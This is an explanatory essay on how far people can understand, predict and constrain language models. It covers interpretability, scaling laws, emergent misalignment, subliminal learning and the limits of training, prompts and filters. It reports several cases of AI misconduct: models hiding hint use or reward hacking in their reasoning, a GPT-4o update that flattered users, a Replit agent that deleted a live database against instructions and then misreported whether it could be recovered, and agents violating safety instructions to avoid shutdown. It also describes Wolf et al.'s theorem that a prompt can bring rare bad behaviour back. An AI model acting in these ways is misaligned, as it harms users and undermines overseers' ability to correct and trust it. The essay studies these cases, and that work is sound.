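This is good evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps, but weaker evidence that interpretability does. The successful teams could use sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, and an ordinary semantic search of those documents also worked well. An auditor's job is easier when they can look up documents that describe the goal they are trying to find. With only four teams, the experiment also can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill and luck.

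Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same kind of model with attribution graphs, this time knowing about the goal. They found a feature for the flaws of reward models that was active in all 100 short dialogues, whatever the topic, but in only one when they gave the model the same sentences without the dialogue format. Suppressing this group of features cut the probability that the model would start a verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. The researchers had trained the model directly to add chocolate, however, and much of that habit depended on other features that were active for any recipe. A single goal can therefore cause some of a model's odd habits and only partly cause others, and finding the goal is not enough to show which are which.

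### When simpler tools did better

A readable list of features can be less useful for a practical task than a simpler tool. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those used to build the detector. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a single weighted sum of a layer's values, trained on labelled examples to detect one property. The probe did better, though it takes little compute and uses no dictionary of features. After this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

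*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) came to a similar conclusion on other tasks. Simple methods without autoencoders achieved similar results in finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, where autoencoders had at first looked promising.

These results don't undermine the account of addition, which rests on changing the model's features and watching the answer change, but they do undermine the hope that an autoencoder recovers every feature that matters. If its list contained a clean feature for harmful intent, a detector built on the list should have at least matched a probe. A successful probe, however, explains very little. It can show that a layer contains information about harmful intent in a simple form, but not how the model computed that information or whether the model uses it.

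### Models built to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a different kind of model from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models that OpenAI researchers trained with most weights forced to zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so unrelated computations have fewer ways to mix.

The researchers compared such a sparse model with an ordinary, dense one that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it good at the task. The part that remained, the circuit for that task, was on average about 16 times smaller in the sparse model. When they instead removed only the circuit, performance collapsed. This second test matters because a circuit that can do a task might not be the one the model normally relies on.

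*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. In sparse models, researchers could explain what a substantial fraction of the remaining weights do, far more than in dense ones. So part of the opacity of today's models comes from how developers build them, and they could in principle build them differently. But a clear circuit in a specially built research model doesn't explain the dense models that people use. The OpenAI researchers did train connections, called bridges, that translate between a sparse model and an existing dense one, and these may turn out to be the more useful part of the work.

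### Whether neurons are readable after all

In 2026 several groups went back to analyzing models by their neurons and questioned whether researchers had needed to give up that approach. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description based on neurons can be as sparse as one based on autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons.

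The boldest version of this claim came in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay counts the positive and negative values of a neuron's activity separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, in a 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, researchers could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by their most generous measure.

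The difference comes partly from better tools and partly from a change in what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began in training by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up also responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who had watched the neuron develop would see a single job that had spread to nearby cases, though its inputs might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron. Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on what one counts as a single job and how much weak activity one includes, and calls it a rough indication, not a precise measurement.

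*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic, avoids some of this vagueness by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were more scattered, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons stood for something related to the fact.

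In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons are accurate. They gave another AI model a description and asked it whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in a newer Qwen model, and its average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They still found some neurons with truly unrelated functions.

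A pseudonymous reply from late November makes that last figure less encouraging. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the largest model, a 500-token answer therefore involves about 143 million neuron activations, counting repeats. Even if a person could read every one, together they would not form an explanation anyone could follow. The problem is the same as in checking BLOOM's sums by hand, but much less severe because the parts are labelled.

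It is also unclear how much of this carries over to the strongest commercial models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check Goodfire's methods on models whose architectures are secret, but thinks at least some of the work should transfer.

### What happens to superposition

The 2026 findings weaken the standard account of superposition, mainly its implications for neurons. If most neurons have one main function and very few contribute two unrelated concepts at once, an observer can learn much more from a single neuron than that account suggests, at least in the models these groups studied.

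But a model could also overlap its features in the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream is much narrower than all the layers of neurons that write to it combined, so it needs compression more than they do. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise for the model to work. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and the French–dog–contract example could still fairly describe how layers pass information to each other.

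Even if every feature or neuron had a perfect label, overlap in the stream would still get in the way of an explanation. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how features that share a narrow stream can end up with strong connections that do nothing useful or even do harm. Anyone trying to work out the model's mechanism from those connections would see links that play no real part in it.

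### Whether written reasoning is an explanation

Many models write out their working in plain language before each answer, and people can read it without a transcoder. This working could provide the explanation that the OECD found missing, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out with the graph of its computation in three cases. Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out steps that matched its graph, which contained a real computation of the square root of 64. Asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation. In the third case, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4 as the answer. The model divided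 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine it had calculated. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's working changed to fit. The researchers describe the examples as somewhat artificial and had a good idea in advance of what they would find.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C. If a model switched to C when the hint was present, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models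 on tasks where they could get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These figures are strong evidence against treating written reasoning as a full record, but a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, published in July 2025 by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, repeated experiments of this kind with harder tasks. When a model needed the written steps to do the task at all, its reasoning revealed its intentions, and it learned to hide them only with considerable help. A model's own tokens are fed back into it, so it can store intermediate results in its written reasoning, where they can be inspected.

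A model's written reasoning is therefore better evidence about long calculations than about motives or quick judgements. It can reveal, for example, that the model made a mistake in the fourth step of a proof. But the absence of an applicant's nationality from the reasoning behind a loan recommendation is poor evidence that nationality played no role.

### From one prompt to a whole behaviour

An attribution graph explains a single token on a single prompt. To explain a behaviour, such as how a model adds or when it makes things up, researchers need an account that holds across prompts. They have got furthest with arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues looked at all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between those features made sense, and they formed a more general version of the mechanism for 36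 + 59. When the researchers did not limit themselves to one narrow topic, many of the strongest connections were between features with no clear relation to each other.

Explanations of less tidy behaviour are sketchier. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline questions by default, and that features for familiar names suppress this default. In one case, a researcher's name was familiar enough to switch off the default, and the model attributed an invented paper to that researcher. This mechanism is a plausible cause of many invented facts, and changing the features involved can make the model answer questions it would otherwise decline. But the explanation rests on a few examples in one model, and it does not cover how the model comes to treat a name as familiar enough to suppress the default.

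Researchers partly understand how generative models reach their outputs. They understand parts of some computations well enough to change an answer in a way they predicted, and for small sums in one model they have something close to the whole mechanism. Nobody can yet give a comparable explanation for most of what people use the models for, such as a page of legal advice or an agent's decision to send an email.

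## What can and cannot be predicted about a model's behaviour

The OECD reasons that nobody can predict how a model will behave because nobody understands how it reaches its outputs. *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, similarly attributes these models' unreliability to internal mechanisms that even their developers do not yet understand, and adds that nobody can fully predict how the models will behave.

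How well people can predict a model's behaviour depends on what they are trying to predict. Developers can forecast quite well how accurately a planned model will predict text on average, and less well how it will score on a test, such as one in mathematics. They have often been badly wrong about how a change in training would affect particular answers, such as a reply to a customer who asks for a refund.

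### Average loss

Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they want to know how good it will be before they start. They use scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with about 70 million to 16 billion weights and fitted this formula to their final losses:

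L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what people write is not fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having limited training data. Researchers choose E, A, B, a and b to match the losses of models they have already trained. The exponents a and b determine how fast the extra loss shrinks as N and D grow.

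*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate this work, lists the original values as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives

1.6934 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849 ≈ 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 ≈ 1.92

At that loss, the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 15%, as a geometric average. Gopher has 280 billion weights but only 300 billion training tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.693 + 0.053 + 0.221 ≈ 1.97. The two models took about the same computing power to train, so the formula implies that Gopher was too big for the amount of training it got. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test this idea, and it outperformed Gopher, which supported the idea. Chinchilla was over four times as large as any model used to fit the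 formula, and predicting that it would beat Gopher did not require knowing what any of its weights did.

Scaling laws are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The replication used data from the original study and got significantly different values for the constants. The practical advice to increase model size and training data in roughly equal proportion has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes this to a and b being nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to weights almost constant as the compute budget grows.

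A formula can also fit past models well and still forecast poorly. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to all the original runs, and it matched them well. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less computing power and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much, the match got worse. Their own formula, which imitates a simplified version of the training process, gave better predictions at up to 1,000 times the computing power, though only for models with up to 2 billion weights.

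Forecasts also depend on the choice of constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as the standard method's choice but gave very different forecasts. Forecasts of the computing power a model would need to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

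The loss curve is very flat at large sizes. By Hoffmann and colleagues' values, using 14 times Chinchilla's computing power would lower the loss only from 1.92 to about 1.85. A forecaster can therefore predict the loss almost correctly while badly misjudging the computing power needed to reach it.

### Test scores

A model with a lower loss is not always better at the tasks people buy it for. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that developers could predict the average loss of large models but not which specific abilities they would have. Later that year, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. If abilities do appear without warning, developers cannot use tests on small models to find out what a large one will be able to do.

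Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a correct answer has five tokens, the test gives no partial credit, and the model gets each token right independently. If its accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its test score rises faster and faster, from 3% to 17% to 59%.

According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), well-chosen measures make progress look less irregular, but some jumps remain.

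Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as models grew, jumped suddenly, moved up and down, or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The two studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could overcome these problems.

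Later work has been more successful. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple formula based on training compute if the ratio of training tokens to weights stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. These forecasts don't require anyone to understand how either network works. Their average error was 1.99% across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve.

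These methods work best when a developer repeats a familiar training process on a larger scale. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that two models with nearly the same loss can perform very differently on tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that fine-tuning and other training after pre-training can change scores substantially, even when the computing power used for pre-training stays the same. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from these later stages. It also calls performance "jagged" because leading systems do well on some hard tasks and fail at some that look easier. A good forecast of the average score therefore does not show which easy tasks a model will fail.

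### Narrow training with broad effects

Small changes in training have produced the clearest surprises. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked it questions unrelated to code. It gave bad answers of this kind in 20% of samples on eight questions the researchers had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

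Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. A reviewer checking the training data for political or violent content would have found nothing worrying, and could not have told the harmful version from the harmless one by looking only at the code.

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also caused the effect, so it is not specific to code. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice, which a human checker would more easily miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

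They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after this training. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice can change its answers on every subject. One explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters in pre-training, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes a nasty character more active, because this raises the probability of the bad advice and so lowers the loss. The character's other habits then appear in the model's answers too.

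In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on other models. They fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were then misaligned, against less than 0.5% after training on good advice in the same fields. In one model trained only on good advice, strengthening a single feature raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect, which is fairly strong evidence that the character features help to cause the behaviour. But the features that had increased most in fine-tuning did not have the strongest effect, so the researchers still had to test them one by one.

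Nadaf's own experiments, on a model with 14 billion weights, only partly support the explanation. Blocking a small set of character-related directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. In a separate comparison, the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found did not reappear, so a developer who relied on it would have predicted this model's behaviour wrongly. Flawed code led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of samples, and the same code with an educational purpose did so in 4.5% to 8.0%.

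It is not settled what kind of data causes emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found that web pages written by humans did not reliably cause it, even when the pages strongly activated the relevant features, but AI-written questions and answers with the same content did. However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found broad misalignment after training on human-written answers from a chemistry forum, and the answers with the most downvotes caused more of it. The two results may be consistent if the question-and-answer format matters more than who wrote the text, but neither study tested this directly.

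Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly, using only the model's internal values on those questions before fine-tuning. Their predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in the scores. This is much better than guessing, but they first had to fit the predictor to scores from models that had already undergone the bad training. A developer who wants to avoid that training would not have those scores.

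The rates are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a November 2026 study of how to measure the effect, cites evidence that they change substantially when researchers apply a different judge or threshold to the same answers. According to the study, the reason narrow training generalises so broadly is also still contested.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In emergent misalignment the training data at least contained something bad. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems to contain no trace of it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works like this:

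1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They throw out every answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators, which leaves 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student never gets the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student many times what its favourite animal is.

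In the best result with the student's usual system prompt, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues had also tried this with misaligned teachers, and Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that the students gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could do no better than chance at telling which ones went with which trait.

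There is a simple mathematical reason why this could happen, which *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights θ₀, and that the teacher's weights then move a distance ε in a direction d of length 1, so that they become θ₀ + εd. Training on the numbers moves the student's weights by a small amount δ. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

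‖δ − εd‖² − ε² = ‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · d)

If δ points even slightly in the direction d, and is small enough, the result is negative and the student ends up closer to the teacher. For example, suppose ε is 1 and the student takes a step of length 0.1, with a component of 0.05 in the teacher's direction. The squared distance changes by 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09. The student was only learning to continue lists of numbers, but the same weights also affect its answers about animals.

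This derivation assumes that the two models start out the same, and Cloud and colleagues found the effect only between very similar models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found the effect, though much weaker, between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% did, which is still far more than chance would produce, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

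Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of training a small add-on known as LoRA, and mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect by adjusting all the weights of a different, much smaller model, so LoRA cannot be its only cause.

They also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models but only 5% to 36% in another, so how often each number appears explains a large part of the effect in some models and a small part in others. A developer who read and filtered the data would not have found the trait, and nobody can yet say in general when it will carry over.

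### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers found both of those effects in experiments designed to look for problems. In April 2025 OpenAI was similarly surprised by a product already in public use, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

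OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the company ran before releasing the update. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. The combined model's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for flattery, and the company decided to release the update.

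OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery, and that user ratings had probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

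Opacity was only part of the problem. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and anyone could guess, without knowing the model's weights, that people give a thumbs-up to compliments. But OpenAI could not work out from the separate changes how the combined model would behave. It had to train the model and then test it, and it did not test for flattery. A suitable test might well have caught the problem.

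### Known rules, unknown results

The argument assumes that people who understood a system would be able to predict it. That is often false, even for very simple systems. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each of them on or off, that all change at the same time according to a fixed rule. The one that mathematicians call Rule 110 works like this: a cell that is off turns on if its right-hand neighbour is on, and a cell that is on turns off only if both of its neighbours are on. If a single cell is on at the start, the next five rows, with 1 for on and 0 for off, are

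11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001

Anybody can learn the cellular automaton Rule 110 in a minute, and nothing about it is hidden. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that, with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever finish. So no general method can determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear, and in many cases people have to run the automaton and wait.

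The outcome of a game against a strong chess engine is easier to predict than the engine's moves. An amateur will have great trouble guessing its next move, since anyone who could always do so would play as well as the engine. But the amateur can be almost certain of losing. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99% of the available points, and the gap between a top engine and an amateur is much larger than that. This prediction relies only on past results, so it would be just as good if the engine chose its moves with a neural network that nobody could interpret.

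So the third step of the argument is false as a general rule, because an opaque system can be quite predictable and a system can be unpredictable without being opaque. For example, researchers use scaling laws to forecast the loss of language models whose weights they cannot interpret.

The OECD's worry still has some basis, because forecasts from past results are good only as long as new cases resemble the old ones, and it takes some understanding to know which cases do. The chess player's confidence rests on thousands of ordinary games. If the organisers changed how the knight moves, the engine's rating would no longer be a good reason to expect it to win, and a person would need to know something about how it picks its moves. With language models, it is hard to tell when a new case differs from the old ones in a way that matters. Flawed code and opinions about dictators seemed unrelated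 until Betley and colleagues found that training a model on flawed code affected what it said about dictators. Cloud told Scientific American that the current way of training models "makes no guarantees about what it will do in novel contexts".

Understanding how a system works gives people grounds for predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Nobody can foresee every pattern that the cellular automaton Rule 110 will produce, but some predictions about it hold for any number of steps. For example, an off cell turns on only if its right-hand neighbour is on, so a pattern can never spread to the right of its rightmost on cell. Someone who had only watched the pattern for a thousand steps might notice that it had not spread to the right, but could not explain why that should continue.

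Nobody has anything this firm for a language model, but partial understanding has helped a little. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples in different proportions. Their test found no misalignment until 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The toxic persona feature was already much more active with 5% bad examples, when the test still found no misalignment.

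The feature was also more active in a model that the researchers had trained to cheat on programming problems. That model also scored 0% on the same test, but in other tests it deceived users and undermined oversight more often. In both cases the feature's activity was a sign of a problem that the main behavioural test had missed. However, the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, and they do not know whether the method would work for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

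## Ways of constraining behaviour and what each one guarantees

People can sometimes constrain behaviour they cannot predict. A fence keeps a dog in the garden even when the owner cannot predict where the dog will run next. The fourth step of the argument, that nobody can constrain behaviour that nobody can predict, is therefore wrong as a general rule. Whether people can constrain a generative model in a similar way depends on what they want to prevent.

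Training a dog to stay in the garden produces a tendency, which is behaviour that training or instructions make more or less likely, with exceptions still possible. A fence around the garden is a hard limit. In an AI system, a hard limit makes certain outputs or actions impossible while it works as designed, and it is enforced by something other than the model's own choice of output. Hard limits can also fail, as when a fence has a hole in it, but for different reasons than tendencies do.

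The difference matters most when a model has many users. Suppose training has reduced a bad answer to one conversation in a million. A service with ten million conversations a day would still produce about ten such answers daily on average, and the chance of a day without any would be about 1 in 22,000.

### Training on feedback or on written principles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the answers that people prefer more probable. Developers can replace some of the human judges with written principles. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a principle, such as a ban on helping with crimes, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers, then have an AI model compare pairs of answers by the same principles and use its judgements as feedback. The principles are in plain language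 but, like the rules for DeepMind's Sparrow, they affect the finished model only through its weights.

Developers can train a model to behave differently without understanding its weights, because gradient descent finds the changes. But training gives them no guarantee about any particular answer. Each token's score z is converted into a probability using exp(z), which is always above zero, so every token keeps some probability. If training lowers an unlikely token's score by 7, the token becomes about 1,100 times less likely but is still possible.

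Operators often discard the least probable tokens before sampling, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token. Both methods reduce some tokens' probabilities to zero, but which tokens they exclude depends on the model's scores for the given text, so a token excluded for one text may be allowed for another. Training can also have unforeseen effects, as when fine-tuning on flawed code changed a model's answers about dictators.

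### A theorem about behaviour that training only makes rare

If training only makes a behaviour rare, is there always some text that brings it back? Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that there is, for a simplified picture of a language model. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

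P₋ is an ill-behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the ill-behaved source's share before any prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness. The model's score is the average rating of the sentences it might produce next.

Text that the model receives changes the two shares. After a text s, the odds of the ill-behaved source against the well-behaved one are

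α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose α is one in a million, and the ill-behaved source is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other to produce each sentence of the text. The odds in favour of the ill-behaved source start at one to a million, are about even after seven sentences, and reach about 485 to 1 after ten.

The theorem needs three assumptions. The share α must be above zero. The ill-behaved source must have an average score of γ or lower, where γ is some negative number, whatever text comes before. And the two sources must stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence from P₋ raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than some fixed amount β on average, however long the text already is. Then for any small number ε there is a text with a length of

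(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, extra training buys little. If β is 2, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds about three and a half sentences to this length. Having the model write a thousand answers and keeping only the best-scoring one adds the same again.

The assumptions are the obvious thing to challenge. Any probability distribution can be split in two, so writing the model as a mixture is harmless by itself. Requiring the bad part to stay bad after every possible text is much more demanding. The proven result is narrower than Wolf and colleagues' description of it as covering any behaviour with a finite probability. A model gives every sentence some probability, but that doesn't mean it contains a source that stays ill-behaved once it dominates. For example, a model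 that tended to apologise after each rude sentence would not fit the assumption.

Wolf and colleagues have some evidence that real models come close. Nobody knows how to extract the two true sources, so they used versions of Meta's Llama 2 as stand-ins. A chat model's behaviour then shifted within a few sentences, roughly as the formula predicts. They tested only one family of models and a couple of behaviours, and they leave it to later work to find out how real models break down into parts. They also acknowledge that scoring a sentence is messier in practice than assigning it a single true number.

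A text that would trigger unwanted behaviour may be too long for a model to accept, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that a cap on input length could in theory protect a model. But such texts can be only a few sentences long, and a cap short enough to exclude them would leave the model of little use.

The theorem also applies only to a model with fixed weights that people influence through text. It doesn't cover a separate program that blocks an answer, or changes to the model's internal values while it runs, which Wolf and colleagues think deserve more attention. The theorem would hold even for a model that people understood completely, as long as α was above zero. Understanding the model might help developers remove a behaviour altogether, but the theorem still applies if they only make it rare.

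### System prompts and other instructions

Anyone can write a system prompt in a few minutes without knowing anything about the model's weights. It takes effect immediately, which is why OpenAI changed the system prompt first when ChatGPT began to flatter its users. But a system prompt only shifts the probabilities of outputs, so it makes a behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that a text can still overcome such a prompt, and that the length that is enough to do so grows in proportion to the prompt's.

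Instructions can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

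The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of what happened inside the model, for the same reason that Claude's description of carrying the one was poor evidence of how it added 36 and 59. Whatever led the model to generate the command, the command worked because the agent had permission to delete the database and had only been asked not to.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published a year later, in July, states that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The panel's 40 scientists, who serve in a personal capacity, also report that evidence of actual violations is accumulating, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The finding is about whether agents follow instructions, and it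 doesn't imply that an agent can delete a database it has no permission to change.

### Filters on input and output

A filter is a separate program that checks a request before the model receives it, or an answer before the user sees it. The simplest filters look for words on a list. Most filters for harmful content are themselves trained models, which score a text and block it if the score is above a threshold.

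A word list can guarantee that a certain string of letters never reaches the user, but the aim is usually to block an idea, which can be expressed in other words. A trained filter tries to detect the idea itself. It can be made to block everything it flags, but there is no guarantee that it will recognise the idea every time.

The choice of threshold is a compromise between missing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If 1,000 in a million requests are harmful, it catches 990 and misses ten. It also blocks 9,990 harmless requests, so about nine in ten blocked requests are harmless. A lower threshold would catch some of the ten missed requests but block many more harmless ones.

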